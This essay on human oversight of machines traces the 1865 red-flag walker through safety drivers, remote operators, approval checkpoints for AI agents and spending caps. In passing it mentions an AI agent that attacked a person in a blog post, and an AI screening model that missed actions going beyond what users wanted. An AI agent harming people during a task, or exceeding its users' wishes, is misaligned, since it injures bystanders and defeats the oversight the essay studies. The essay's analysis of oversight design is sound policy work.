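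The Earl of Carnarvon made this objection when the bill reached the Lords, according to Hansard. He also said the attendant would signal by hand. The bill still did not mention a flag. The Lords sent it to a select committee, and the Act that received royal assent on 5 July required both a flag and a distance of "not less than" sixty yards. Somebody therefore added the flag in that committee or in the last few weeks after it. The longer distance may explain why, since an engine driver could easily miss a raised hand sixty yards away.

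According to Hansard, Lord Kinnaird, who supported the bill, complained that most of the peers first chosen for the committee had already opposed it in public or in private. Carnarvon denied packing the committee but called the bill dangerous, and the House added the names Kinnaird wanted. Hansard also records that the committee had been sitting all day by 15 June. The flag may well have come from the bill's critics.

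### Evidence that the flag frightened horses

Complaints about the flag reached Parliament within six years. According to Hansard, the Earl of Dunmore said in 1871 that the man who carried it was "a positive nuisance" who frightened horses that might have passed the engine quietly. The Earl of Morley agreed but wanted a committee to examine Dunmore's bill before it went further. Two years later an MP, Mr Cawley, proposed dropping the rule and holding each driver responsible for his own acts, without defining in advance what those acts should be. Opponents feared accidents in narrow lanes, according to Hansard, and Cawley withdrew his bill in favour of an inquiry.

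In 1877 Colonel Chaplin told the Commons that witnesses before that inquiry, the committee of 1873, had shown that the flag frightened horses "to a considerable extent". Hansard records another member's reply that 12 of the 15 witnesses made locomotives or had some other interest in promoting them. He said the House should keep this in mind, but did not say that it had biased them. Nobody in these debates cited a trial in which horses met the same engine with and without a flag, though an engine maker could have arranged one cheaply. The evidence is therefore weak, but Morley and some other members with no stated interest in engines also thought that the flag frightened horses.

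Chaplin's bill would have replaced the flag with a red hatband bearing the word "Locomotive" in white letters. One opponent ridiculed this, saying nobody would notice a hatband in a crowded street. He did not object to the flag, but had heard that it was often just a coloured rag on a little stick.

The rule was also easy to follow poorly. Herts Past Policing's *Waving (or not) of a red flag* transcribes a prosecution from Watford, in which a police inspector followed an engine through the market place. The attendant was 125 to 130 yards ahead, more than twice the legal minimum, carrying something rolled up under his arm.

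### The reform of 1878 and the end of the walker

In 1878 the government proposed to drop the flag and the rule that the third man walk in front, but to keep him to help horses past the engine when necessary. Colonel Beaumont wanted to drop the third man too. He said the man's duty seemed to be to frighten the horses first and assist them afterwards, and that one of the two men on the engine could jump down if a horse needed help. He proposed letting local authorities require a third man where they saw a need. George Sclater-Booth, the minister in charge, answered that it was almost impossible to predict when one would be needed.

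Others thought the government was removing the useful part of the rule. According to Hansard, Alexander Beresford Hope told the House that where the man walked mattered more than the flag, because a man in front could stop a carriage before it got into trouble, while one beside the engine could only try to rescue it. MPs kept the government's clause by 185 votes to 76, but the final Act required the man to walk at least twenty yards ahead. This gave Beresford Hope most of what he wanted, although at that distance the carriage in the earlier example would have had only three seconds.

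The Act also let counties make byelaws "for regulating the use of locomotives upon any highway", and some used this power to keep the flag requirement. Henry Hewetson, the English agent for Benz engines, complied with such a rule by sending his young son ahead with an inch of red ribbon tied to a pencil, which infuriated the police, according to Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023).

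In 1896 Parliament heard inaccurate accounts of the law. Hansard records that in April the minister introducing the light locomotive bill told the Lords that a motor tricycle needed three attendants, one of them forty yards ahead with a flag, and that in June the Commons heard that the distance was twenty yards and the flag was red. The national Act had not required a flag for eighteen years. The constable who stopped Mr Arnold's car that year knew the law better. He asked for three people, one of them walking in front, and did not mention a flag, according to Motor Sport.

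According to UK Parliament's text, the Act of 1896 exempted vehicles under three tons from needing an attendant but required them to carry a bell or another means of giving warning. Regulations made later that year required drivers to stop when a person in charge of a restive horse raised a hand. Drivers of light vehicles therefore still had to give warning and stop when signalled, but no longer bore the cost of an attendant on foot. Crew rules still applied to heavier engines in 1916, when Commercial Motor explained them.

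### Vermont's law and the Pennsylvania story

Vermont's law of 1894 required the owner of a steam carriage to send a person "of mature age" an eighth of a mile ahead to warn people with horses. This person carried a red light at night. The distance, 220 yards, was nearly four times the British one. The carriage in the earlier example would have had 32 seconds of warning, but the attendant would have been too far away to help with the horse, and the driver could hardly have seen a signal to stop. Vermont had very few steam carriages, so the law's repeal after two years is poor evidence of whether such a warning worked.

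Accounts of Vermont's law often mention a stranger bill from Pennsylvania. In 1896, the state's legislature is said to have voted unanimously to require any motorist who met livestock to stop, take the car apart as fast as possible and hide the pieces behind bushes until the animals were calm. The governor reportedly vetoed the bill.

The story is almost certainly false. Pennsylvania's legislature met only in odd-numbered years at the time and held no session in 1896, so it could not have passed the bill. The bill's wording closely resembles comic rules that newspapers of the following decade attributed to a farmers' anti-automobile society in Pennsylvania. Another of those rules required motorists to send up a rocket every mile at night.

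### Safety drivers and California's permits

Today's closest counterpart to the walker is the safety driver, who sits in a self-driving car during testing and takes over when it makes a mistake. California lets companies remove this person in stages, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a separate permit for each stage. A company can hold one permit without the next.

| Permit | Person in the car | Main conditions |
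|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver (rules in force since 2014) | A trained test driver, ready to take control | $5 million in insurance or other security; reports of collisions |
| Driverless testing (since 2018) | None needed | A communication link to a remote operator; a plan for dealing with police and fire crews |
| Deployment (driverless use since 2018) | None needed | Evidence that the car is ready for public use on the roads and in the conditions the company names |

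A taxi company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers and charge them. Waymo received California's first driverless testing permit in October 2018 but could not sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until August 2023.

The stages also let officials require an attendant again. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about twenty feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits but left in place its permit to test with a safety driver. Parliament had no such middle course in 1896, because it could only require a walker for light vehicles or drop the requirement.

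For years California set no minimum mileage for moving from one stage to the next. In 2025 the DMV proposed 50,000 test miles per stage for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Even 500,000 miles is far too few to measure the risk of death, since American drivers travel about 80 million miles per road death. But it would expose faults that occur every few thousand miles.

A safety driver does not always provide the protection that regulators assume when they issue a permit. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking at a phone until about a second before the crash.

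Uber had made the safety driver's job harder. The previous autumn, it had cut the crew in each test car from two people to one. It had also disabled the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking while its own software was driving, and relied on the safety driver instead. A law that requires an attendant should also forbid companies to switch off other protections because an attendant is present.

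The case also raised a question that Mr Hunt had put to the Commons in 1865. According to Hansard, he thought it would be unjust to punish an owner who sent out the right number of attendants if one of them neglected his duty. Arizona prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Yet the NTSB also blamed Uber for failing to supervise its safety drivers or guard against the inattention that comes from watching a mostly reliable machine. A rule that punishes only the attendant gives a company little reason to supervise attendants or help them stay alert.

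Some attendant duties survive because another rule depends on someone being present. American truck drivers must put warning triangles on the road when their trucks break down, which a truck with nobody aboard cannot do. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, asked for permission to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The federal government refused in late 2024 but agreed in October 2025. The driver's duty was to warn others, which a machine could do, as the bell did in 1896.

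### Remote staff

Once the safety driver leaves, people usually still help the cars remotely. When a Waymo car cannot interpret a scene, it sends a question to remote staff, who answer or suggest a path while the software keeps control. In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Cruise said in 2023 that it had roughly one remote worker for every 15 to 20 cars and that each car needed help 2 to 4 percent of the time.

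If an attendant costs $30 an hour and a taxi runs 16 hours a day all year, making two trips an hour, removing the attendant saves about $175,000 a year, or $15 a trip.

| | One attendant per car | One attendant per twenty cars |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per trip | $15 | $0.75 |
| Cost per car per year | $175,200 | $8,760 |
| Cost per year for 1,000 cars | $175.2 million | $8.76 million |

A driverless taxi with its own attendant costs about as much in wages as an ordinary taxi, and it also needs expensive sensors. A company can afford that during a trial but not as a business. Moving the attendant out of the car does not reduce wages if each car still needs one. In January 2026, when Tesla began running taxis in Austin without a safety monitor aboard, observers reported company cars following some of them.

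Sharing an attendant causes a different kind of delay. If twenty cars share one attendant and each needs help 3 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need help at once about 12 percent of the time, and all but one of them will have to wait. Pooling more cars and attendants nearly eliminates these waits. With 1,000 cars and 50 attendants, an average of 30 cars need help at any moment, and the number almost never exceeds 50.

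That calculation fails when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treated dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm it was safe to go. The company said the surge of requests created a backlog, and some cars stood still and added to the congestion. If a fifth of the 1,000 cars had asked for help at once, 50 attendants would have faced 200 requests. A rule on remote staff should therefore specify how quickly they must answer in a citywide emergency, as well as how many cars each may oversee.

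Remote staff can also be wrong. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a question about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the signals were still flashing, according to the NTSB's preliminary account.

### Escorts for pavement robots

San Francisco adopted a rule in December 2017 that closely resembles the Act of 1865. After a proposed ban failed to win enough support, the city allowed companies to test delivery robots on pavements if a human operator stayed within thirty feet. The robots could go no faster than 3 mph and had to give way to pedestrians. The city also capped their number and confined them to a few mostly industrial areas.

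An escort thirty feet away can move a robot that blocks a wheelchair, which remote staff cannot always do. But the escort walks the whole route and could carry the parcel, so a permanent escort requirement would have removed the reason for using the robots. The expense of escorts was tolerable for a time because the city had written the rule for testing and allowed no commercial service under it.

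### Human approval of a software agent's actions

For a software agent, the attendant is usually a person who must approve an action before the agent takes it. An agent about to send a payment can wait an hour for approval, usually without harm to anyone, whereas a safety driver has very little time to notice a mistake because a car at 40 mph covers almost sixty feet in a second.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends that organisations choose checkpoints where an agent must stop for human approval, rather than have people approve every step. These checkpoints are meant especially for actions that are serious or hard to reverse, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. Unusual behaviour by the agent can also trigger a check. The framework warns that people come to trust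 a system that has worked well before, and it recommends training reviewers and auditing whether their reviews work. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems know about this tendency and be able to stop the systems.

Checkpoints greatly reduce the time a user spends on approvals. Suppose the car-buying agent from the first section takes 200 steps. Approving every step at 15 seconds each would take the user 50 minutes, possibly longer than doing much of the job unaided. If the agent asks only before it writes to a new seller, shares personal details or pays, it might make eight requests. The user could spend a full minute on each and finish in eight minutes.

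Users seem to approve most of what agents ask. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people using Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure does not show that users were careless. But the company worried that so many requests led people to stop paying attention, and it introduced a mode in which a second AI model screens actions instead. That model missed 17 percent of a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for people, so these numbers do not show which check is safer.

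### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War, when radar operators had to watch screens for hours. In an experiment published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer for two hours and report whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than 25 percent in each half hour after that. Leighton's attendant, talking to the man on the engine, behaved much as this research would predict.

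Reliable machines make the problem worse. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) asked 24 volunteers to fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and occasionally missed a fault. Volunteers caught about 33 percent of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82 percent when it varied. In a second experiment, volunteers had only the gauges to watch and caught nearly all of the failures. An attendant with no other duties may therefore do far better than one who must also answer messages or manage twenty cars.

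An automated aid can also make people less alert. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task, half of them with an aid that failed to report certain events. Students with the aid responded to 59 percent of those events, compared with 97 percent for students without it, although both groups could see the same instruments.

These laboratory tasks are simpler than supervising a modern agent, but a more recent experiment found a similar weakness. Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with an AI agent on everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Participants too easily trusted plans that looked plausible but were wrong. Their involvement helped when the agent had a good plan and they could correct its execution.

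The value of a human attendant also depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. An attendant who helps in the first year of a technology may therefore cause errors later, as the remote worker did in Austin.

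### Deciding where an attendant is worth the cost

An attendant adds protection when the person can notice a danger that the machine misses and has time to prevent it. The man who walked sixty yards ahead of an engine met both conditions in a winding lane, because he could see round a bend that hid the road from the driver. On a straight road with horses used to engines, he mostly added the expense of his wage. A person asked to approve an agent's large payment also has time to stop it, and may know that the user never meant to spend so much. Someone who must approve every web page an agent opens rarely knows of a problem the agent has missed, and soon stops reading the requests.

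Beaumont's 1878 proposal fits these differences better than the rule Parliament adopted. Beaumont would have required two people everywhere and a third only where a local authority saw a need. A rule for agents could likewise use the list of powers discussed in the previous section, requiring approval for actions that outsiders cannot easily undo and making it optional for the rest.

Officials also need a way to tell when an attendant is no longer useful. They could require companies to record each intervention and have someone check later whether it was right. If reviewers examine 3,000 randomly chosen payments that agents proposed and find none that a person should have stopped, the true rate of such payments is probably below 1 in 1,000. This estimate comes from a standard statistical rule that divides three by the number of cases. Whether the rate is low enough to stop requiring an attendant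 depends on the size of the payments.

A low number of interventions proves nothing if the attendants were not watching. Airport X-ray machines test screeners' attention by inserting false images of weapons into pictures of real luggage, and supervisors count how many the screeners find. A company could similarly plant harmless errors among an agent's requests, such as a payment to the wrong seller that the system would block even if the user approved it. Regulators could then require a minimum catch rate, and a company whose reviewers fell below it would have to send them fewer requests or find another safeguard.

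## Limiting speed, place and scale

A speed limit can partly replace an attendant, because a slower machine gives everyone nearby more time to react. Parliament limited the speed of engines in the first Locomotive Act and had changed the limit five times by 1935. Until the 1930s, Parliament had almost no casualty figures to use in setting it.

### Walking pace in 1865 and 14 mph in 1896

The 1861 speed limits of 10 mph in the country and 5 mph in towns let an engine keep up with most horse traffic. *To the Limit*, a history on the British website Roads.org.uk, says convictions were probably rare because neither drivers nor police had an instrument to measure an engine's speed.

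In 1865 Parliament cut the speed limit from 10 to 4 mph on country roads and from 5 to 2 mph in towns. The main reason was the engine's supposed effect on horses, and 4 mph was also about as fast as the man with the flag could walk. Critics objected that slower engines would obstruct other traffic more. The arithmetic supports this objection. A mile now took an engine 15 minutes instead of 6 in the country, and 30 minutes instead of 12 in town. In a lane too narrow for passing, everyone behind the engine had to wait two and a half times as long.

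These limits were still in force when the first petrol cars arrived. The charges against Mr Arnold in January 1896 included exceeding 2 mph. Popular accounts add that he was doing 8 mph and that a policeman on a bicycle caught him, but neither detail has a good source, according to Snopes' *Walter Arnold, January 1896*.

When MPs debated light locomotives that July, some doubted that the law needed a numerical speed limit, because "furious driving" was already an offence. According to Hansard, Mr Luttrell replied that police judged whether driving was furious largely by how hard the horse was working. A fast horse could do 12 mph without attracting attention, while a slow one whipped up to 10 mph would look furious. A motor showed no strain at any speed, so he proposed a limit of 14 mph.

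Several members wanted a limit of 10 miles an hour, because of sharp corners on country roads and the damage a three-ton vehicle might do to the surface. Sir James Fergusson answered that coaches used to go faster, and that a car could stop more easily than a heavy coach with four horses. An Irish member suggested splitting the difference.

Henry Chaplin, the minister in charge, thought no single speed limit could suit both a quiet country road and the Strand in London. The Solicitor General therefore proposed to keep 14 mph as a ceiling and let the Local Government Board set lower limits. The Board set a general limit of 12 mph, with lower ones for heavier vehicles.

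The Board could lower the limit but could not raise it above 14 mph, so only a new Act could take account of better brakes and steering. Captain Bethell had partly foreseen this problem when he told the House that the machines would improve. An agency that regulates AI agents should be able to raise limits as well as lower them, since experience may show that the first number was too strict.

### Speed traps and the Royal Commission of 1906

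In the 1896 debates, MPs laughed when one of them asked whether cars might one day go at 20 or 25 mph. Seven years later, Parliament set the speed limit at 20 mph. The government's 1903 bill at first had no limit, because number plates would let the police trace dangerous drivers, but MPs insisted on one. The 1903 Act also let the Local Government Board impose a 10 mph limit in particular places at a local authority's request.

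Police enforced the limit with speed traps. Two constables stood a measured distance apart, often a furlong (220 yards), and timed cars between them. At 20 mph, a car covered a furlong in 22.5 seconds. An error of one second changed the result by about 1 mph, enough to matter for a driver close to the limit but not for one doing 30. Motorists complained that the police chose open, straight roads, where timing was easy and speed did the least harm.

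In 1905 a group of motorists founded the Automobile Association (AA), whose patrols warned members of speed traps ahead. After a court held in 1910 that such warnings could amount to obstructing the police, the AA used a coded warning instead. Its patrolmen normally saluted members' cars, and a member who received no salute knew to stop and ask why. Drivers who understood the code could slow down for the trap and then speed up again.

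A Royal Commission under Lord Selby reported on the motor laws in 1906. Cunnane's *Royal conclusions* describes how the majority wanted to abolish the 20 mph limit for light cars and apply a 12 mph limit in towns, villages and dangerous places such as steep hills and sharp corners. Police would then have had to enforce the limit where a fast car was most likely to hit someone. The Commission also proposed a 5 mph limit for heavier vehicles without resilient tyres. *Commercial Motor* objected that this rule already existed on some roads and was bearable only because the police seldom enforced it.

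The new Liberal government was busy with old age pensions and other welfare measures, and did not change the limits. The 20 mph limit therefore lasted until 1930, though by then most drivers ignored it. Even new roads built for fast traffic, such as the Great West Road out of London, at first had the same limit.

Nobody can say how many lives the early limits saved. Before 1926 the government counted accidents that caused death or injury but not the people killed or hurt in them, according to Hansard (1932).

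### The end of the limit in 1930 and its return in 1935

Herbert Morrison, the Labour transport minister, abolished the limit for private cars in the Road Traffic Act 1930. He argued that drivers would take any speed limit to be a reasonable speed, when even 5 or 10 mph could be dangerous with "some fool going round the corner on the wrong side". The police were to prosecute dangerous driving instead. The Act kept limits for some other vehicles, including 30 mph for those that carried more than seven passengers.

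Four years later Parliament voted to bring back a speed limit, 30 mph in built-up areas, which took effect in March 1935. The two changes make a good natural experiment, because the same country had a limit, then none, then a different one within about five years. The deaths in this table come from the Department for Transport's *Reported Road Casualties Great Britain 2012* (2013). The exact vehicle numbers are licences current in the September quarter, from Hansard (1934) and two Commercial Motor articles, *A M. of T. Licence Return* (1931) and *Facts Revealed by Road-vehicle Census*. The rounded vehicle numbers are from the department.

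| Year | Limit for private cars | Deaths | Licensed vehicles | Deaths per 10,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 20 mph | 6,696 | 2,195,712 | 30.5 |
| 1930 | 20 mph | 7,305 | 2,287,326 | 31.9 |
| 1931 | None | 6,691 | 2,213,722 | 30.2 |
| 1932 | None | 6,667 | 2.2 million | about 30 |
| 1933 | None | 7,202 | 2.3 million | about 31 |
| 1934 | None | 7,343 | 2,416,908 | 30.4 |
| 1935 | 30 mph in built-up areas from March | 6,502 | 2,581,027 | 25.2 |
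| 1936 | 30 mph in built-up areas | 6,561 | 2.8 million | about 23 |

Road deaths fell by 8 percent in the first year without a speed limit. Sir William Brass, an MP who opposed speed limits, told the Commons in 1934 that bringing one back would therefore be useless. Colonel Headlam, answering for the government, doubted that anyone could conclude much from the figures, because 1930 had been an unusually bad year. The table supports Headlam, since the death rate per vehicle was almost the same in 1931 as in 1929 and stayed close to 30 until 1934.

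That is weak evidence about speed limits in general. Most drivers had ignored the 20 mph limit, so its repeal may have had little effect on their speed. Repealing a limit that people obeyed could have had a different result.

Injury counts are a less reliable guide than death counts. *To the Limit* credits Morrison with two years of falling accident numbers, but the department's count of injury accidents rose from 157,000 in 1930 to 181,000 in 1931. Better reporting may explain some of the increase, since the 1930 Act tightened the duty to report accidents and made insurance compulsory, which gave injured people more reason to come forward.

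Although the total held steady, annual deaths among cyclists rose by 649 between 1930 and 1934, while deaths among motorcyclists fell by 402 and among pedestrians by 193. Motorcycles had become less common, which probably explains much of the fall in motorcyclist deaths.

### The case for 30 mph

Campaigners for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users helped bring the limit back, according to the history blog Interwar London (2021). Oliver Stanley, the transport minister who took the 1934 bill through the Commons, argued that drivers had to be able to stop when other people made mistakes. If a child runs into the road or a pedestrian steps out behind an umbrella, a driver at 20 or 30 mph may be able to stop in time, but one at 50 or 60 cannot. This argument applied even to careful drivers, so it answered Morrison better than a complaint about bad driving would have.

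In November 1933 Oxford received permission to try a 30 mph limit across the city. Within five months police had prosecuted 164 people for speeding, but only two of them for reckless driving as well. Brass concluded that the police thought the other 162 had endangered nobody. The number of prosecutions is poor evidence for or against the limit. Comparing accidents in Oxford with those in a similar city would have been much more useful.

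Brass moved to remove the limit from the bill and lost by 187 votes to 30, according to Commercial Motor's *Road Transport Activities* (1934). Stanley told the House he had given the limit an end date because it was an experiment. Colonel Moore-Brabazon complained that 30 mph would be too fast in some places and too slow in others, much as Chaplin had argued in 1896. Local authorities could still apply for special limits. The law defined built-up areas by their street lighting, so drivers could usually recognise them.

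### What reduced deaths in 1935

In 1935 deaths fell by 841, or 11 percent, although the number of vehicles rose by 7 percent. At 1934's death rate per vehicle, about 7,840 people would have died, some 1,340 more than did.

The early weekly figures are more informative than the annual total because they show where deaths fell. In the first eight weeks of the limit, deaths were 15.3 percent lower than in the same weeks of 1934 (Hansard, 1935). Mostly urban police areas, where the limit generally applied, accounted for more than three quarters of the reduction. In the 13 weeks to 22 June, deaths were 18.3 percent lower than a year earlier (Hansard, 1935).

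But the government had also introduced pedestrian crossings, again mostly in towns. In London, which got crossings early, deaths fell by 32 percent over nine weeks, about twice the national rate. Moore-Brabazon suggested the crossings deserved some credit. Leslie Hore-Belisha, who had succeeded Stanley, replied that he was "willing to distribute the credit in any way" as long as the results came. The original bill had also proposed heavier penalties for driving offences, according to British Official Wireless' *Toll of Deaths on Road*. The driving test can explain little of the fall that spring, since it became compulsory only in June and applied to new drivers.

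By January 1936 Hore-Belisha was more certain, and said in a broadcast that the year's figures were conclusive proof of the wisdom of controlling speed, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Roads Safer* (1936). The figures were not conclusive, but the limit probably did help, because deaths also fell among people in vehicles, whom pedestrian crossings could hardly have protected. Over the year, deaths fell by 13 percent among pedestrians, 9 percent among cyclists and 11 percent among people in cars and other larger vehicles.

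The size of the fall is also plausible. Injury accidents per vehicle fell by about 10 percent in 1935. Britain's transport department now estimates that each 1 mph cut in average speed reduces accidents by 6 percent, according to the BBC's *How did the UK get the 30mph limit?*. At that rate, a cut of less than 2 mph would explain the whole fall, though the estimate comes from modern roads.

None of these figures measures miles driven. The department's traffic index starts only in 1949, so the number of vehicles has to stand in for exposure, the amount of use that harm is divided by to get a comparable rate. If the average car covered fewer miles in 1935 than in 1934, the true improvement was smaller than it appears.

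### American limits and the Cincinnati vote

American states set different speed limits for town and country from the beginning, as Connecticut did in 1901. In 1904, New York set limits of 10 mph in built-up districts, 15 in villages and 20 in open country. Some states later treated the limit only as evidence, so a driver who exceeded it could still argue in court that the speed had been reasonable.

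All of these limits depended on the police catching the driver. In 1923 about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for an ordinance that would have required every car to have a governor, a mechanical device that stopped it from going faster than 25 mph. Car dealers and motoring groups campaigned against it, and voters rejected it by a wide margin.

A governor set to 25 mph would have made speed traps unnecessary in the city, but it would also have limited the car in the countryside, where most drivers wanted to go faster. Software can now change the limit by location. Rental companies already use it to slow their electric scooters in zones that a city marks on a map and restore full speed outside them. A company can vary the limits on a delivery robot, or on a program that spends money, in the same way.

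### Speed and fleet limits for machines on the street

Driverless taxis obey the same posted limits as other cars, but regulators have set special limits for some automated systems. United Nations rules on automated lane keeping, which many countries apply, at first allowed a car to steer itself on motorways only at speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph). Regulators began with traffic jams, where a mistake was least likely to kill. Since January 2023 the rules have allowed speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph).

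For delivery robots on pavements, Washington state allows 6 mph, Virginia 10 and Pennsylvania 12, while San Francisco's 2017 rule allowed 3. There is too little public data on injuries per mile to show which limit is best. Speed and weight limits need to be set together, because the energy in a collision rises with the weight and with the square of the speed. A 550-pound robot at 12 mph, which Pennsylvania permits, carries about sixty times the energy of an 80-pound robot at 4 mph.

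The objection raised in 1865 also applies to robots on pavements. A robot moving at 3 mph takes almost 14 seconds to cross a sixty-foot street, twice as long as one moving at 6 mph, and it blocks turning cars while it crosses.

Officials can also limit the number of machines. San Francisco allowed three delivery robots per company and nine citywide. In August 2023, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, California's DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. A cap limits total harm even if nobody knows the cause of the fault. It also slows the collection of evidence, since nine robots take a long time to cover enough miles to reveal a rare problem.

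### California's freeway ban

Limits on where vehicles could drive are as old as limits on speed. In January 1896, two weeks before Arnold's offence, George Johnston drove a horseless carriage through central Glasgow on streets closed to locomotives from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. A court fined him two shillings and sixpence, according to Snopes.

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV imposed the same kind of limit on Waymo by barring its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The restriction covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo had been carrying the public on freeways for only about a year.

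Two incidents led to the ban. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In San Francisco another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt in the construction zone and that its cars had hit nothing.

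The company then also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo had now halted freeway rides in California over safety twice that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

The DMV acted on a repeated fault before it had injured anyone. That was reasonable, since people work on foot in construction zones and a car at freeway speed would probably kill anyone it hit. Waymo's good overall crash record is weak evidence that its cars are safe in construction zones, because those zones make up a tiny share of the miles the record covers. The ban also let Waymo keep operating on city streets, where the DMV had not found the same hazard.

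However, limiting where vehicles may drive can move the danger elsewhere. A taxi barred from the freeway to the airport has to take surface streets, which have more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. For human drivers, freeways are the safest American roads per mile. To know whether the ban reduces harm overall, the DMV would need to count collisions on the replacement routes as well as those the ban prevents on freeways. A narrower order, barring the cars only from freeways with scheduled closures, would have diverted less traffic but would have depended on Waymo receiving accurate notice of every closure.

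### Speed, money and copies for software agents

A driver's reaction time turns speed into distance. At 30 mph, a driver who needs a second and a half to react has travelled 66 feet before touching the brake. A software agent has no speed in that sense, but the same reasoning applies to its actions. The most harm it can do before someone stops it depends on four numbers:

harm before a stop = copies running × actions per minute × harm per action × minutes until someone stops it

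A legislature can directly limit an agent's speed, where it operates and its scale, but the reaction time to a fault depends on how soon someone notices it and whether that person has the power to stop the agent.

**Rate of actions.** AI companies limit how many requests a customer can send per minute, mainly to divide computing capacity among customers. Websites block visitors that request too many pages, and a personal Gmail account can send about 500 emails a day. Companies set these limits themselves and can change them at any time. The nearest legal equivalent is in finance. Since 2011, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required brokers to check orders automatically before they reach the market.

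The SEC's rule did not prevent the best-known failure. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, roughly $10 million a minute. Knight's staff were at work and knew something was wrong, but they could not find the cause fast enough. An automatic stop at a loss of $20 million would have ended the episode in about two minutes. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls.

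European Union payment rules already combine a limit on each action with a limit on the running total. A bank may skip the second identity check on an online payment of up to €30, but only until unchecked payments add up to €100 or the customer has made five in a row. Thieves with a stolen card number can therefore take only a small amount this way. Companies that build shopping agents have voluntarily adopted similar limits. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced a payment token that works with only one seller and only up to a set amount.

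**Copies** are the hardest to limit because running a second copy of a software agent takes only more computing time, whereas running a second taxi requires a second car. Few if any laws limit how many copies one person may run in public.

Ticket sales show how easily people get round a limit that applies to each account. The US Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 made it illegal to evade a seller's limit on purchases. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission sued a ticket broker that had allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to a single Taylor Swift concert. The limit was six per customer, and the accounts averaged fewer than six each. Someone running many copies of an agent could get round a limit on each agent in the same way, unless the law counts everything that one owner runs.

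Slowing an agent can also inconvenience other people. An agent that must pause between steps may hold a concert seat or hotel room in its basket for longer, delaying other buyers as the slow engines of 1865 delayed other road users. Limits on rate and scale work best against harms that build up through repetition. A rate limit would not have helped Scott Shambaugh, because the agent attacked him in a single blog post.

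### A cap on a purchasing agent

Suppose a company runs 20 copies of an agent that orders supplies. Each copy may spend up to $200 per purchase and makes at most one purchase a minute. A fault makes every copy reorder the same parts again and again. Monitoring software raises an alarm after 5 minutes, and an employee needs another 10 to read it and shut the agents down. By then the agents may have spent:

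20 copies × 1 purchase a minute × $200 × 15 minutes = $60,000

If the fault starts at night and nobody sees the alarm for eight hours, the total is $1.92 million. The table compares three further limits, each added separately to the $200 limit per purchase.

| Additional limit | Largest spend in 15 minutes | Largest spend in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $1,920,000 |
| One purchase per copy every ten minutes | $8,000 | $192,000 |
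| $5,000 in any hour, all copies together | $5,000 | $40,000 |
| $10,000 in any 24 hours, all copies together | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The hourly limit takes effect first. The agents reach it in their second minute, before the alarm sounds, so the loss in the first hour no longer depends on how quickly the employee reacts. The daily limit matters most at night. A company could sensibly use both, which would hold the loss to $5,000 in the first case and $10,000 in the second.

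Slowing the purchasing rate is a worse option than limiting total spending. It still allows a loss of $192,000 overnight, and it delays every legitimate order. Limits on total spending don't interfere with purchases on a normal day if the company sets them somewhat above its usual spending. When the company needs to spend more, an employee can approve it.

These figures are upper bounds on what the agents could spend. The company might cancel some orders and return some parts, though the sellers would then bear part of the cost.

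The words "all copies together" are important. If each copy had its own limit of $5,000 an hour, none would reach it in the first 15 minutes, and the company could still lose the full $60,000. The company could also double the amount it was allowed to spend by starting another twenty copies.

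## Registering machines and making them identifiable

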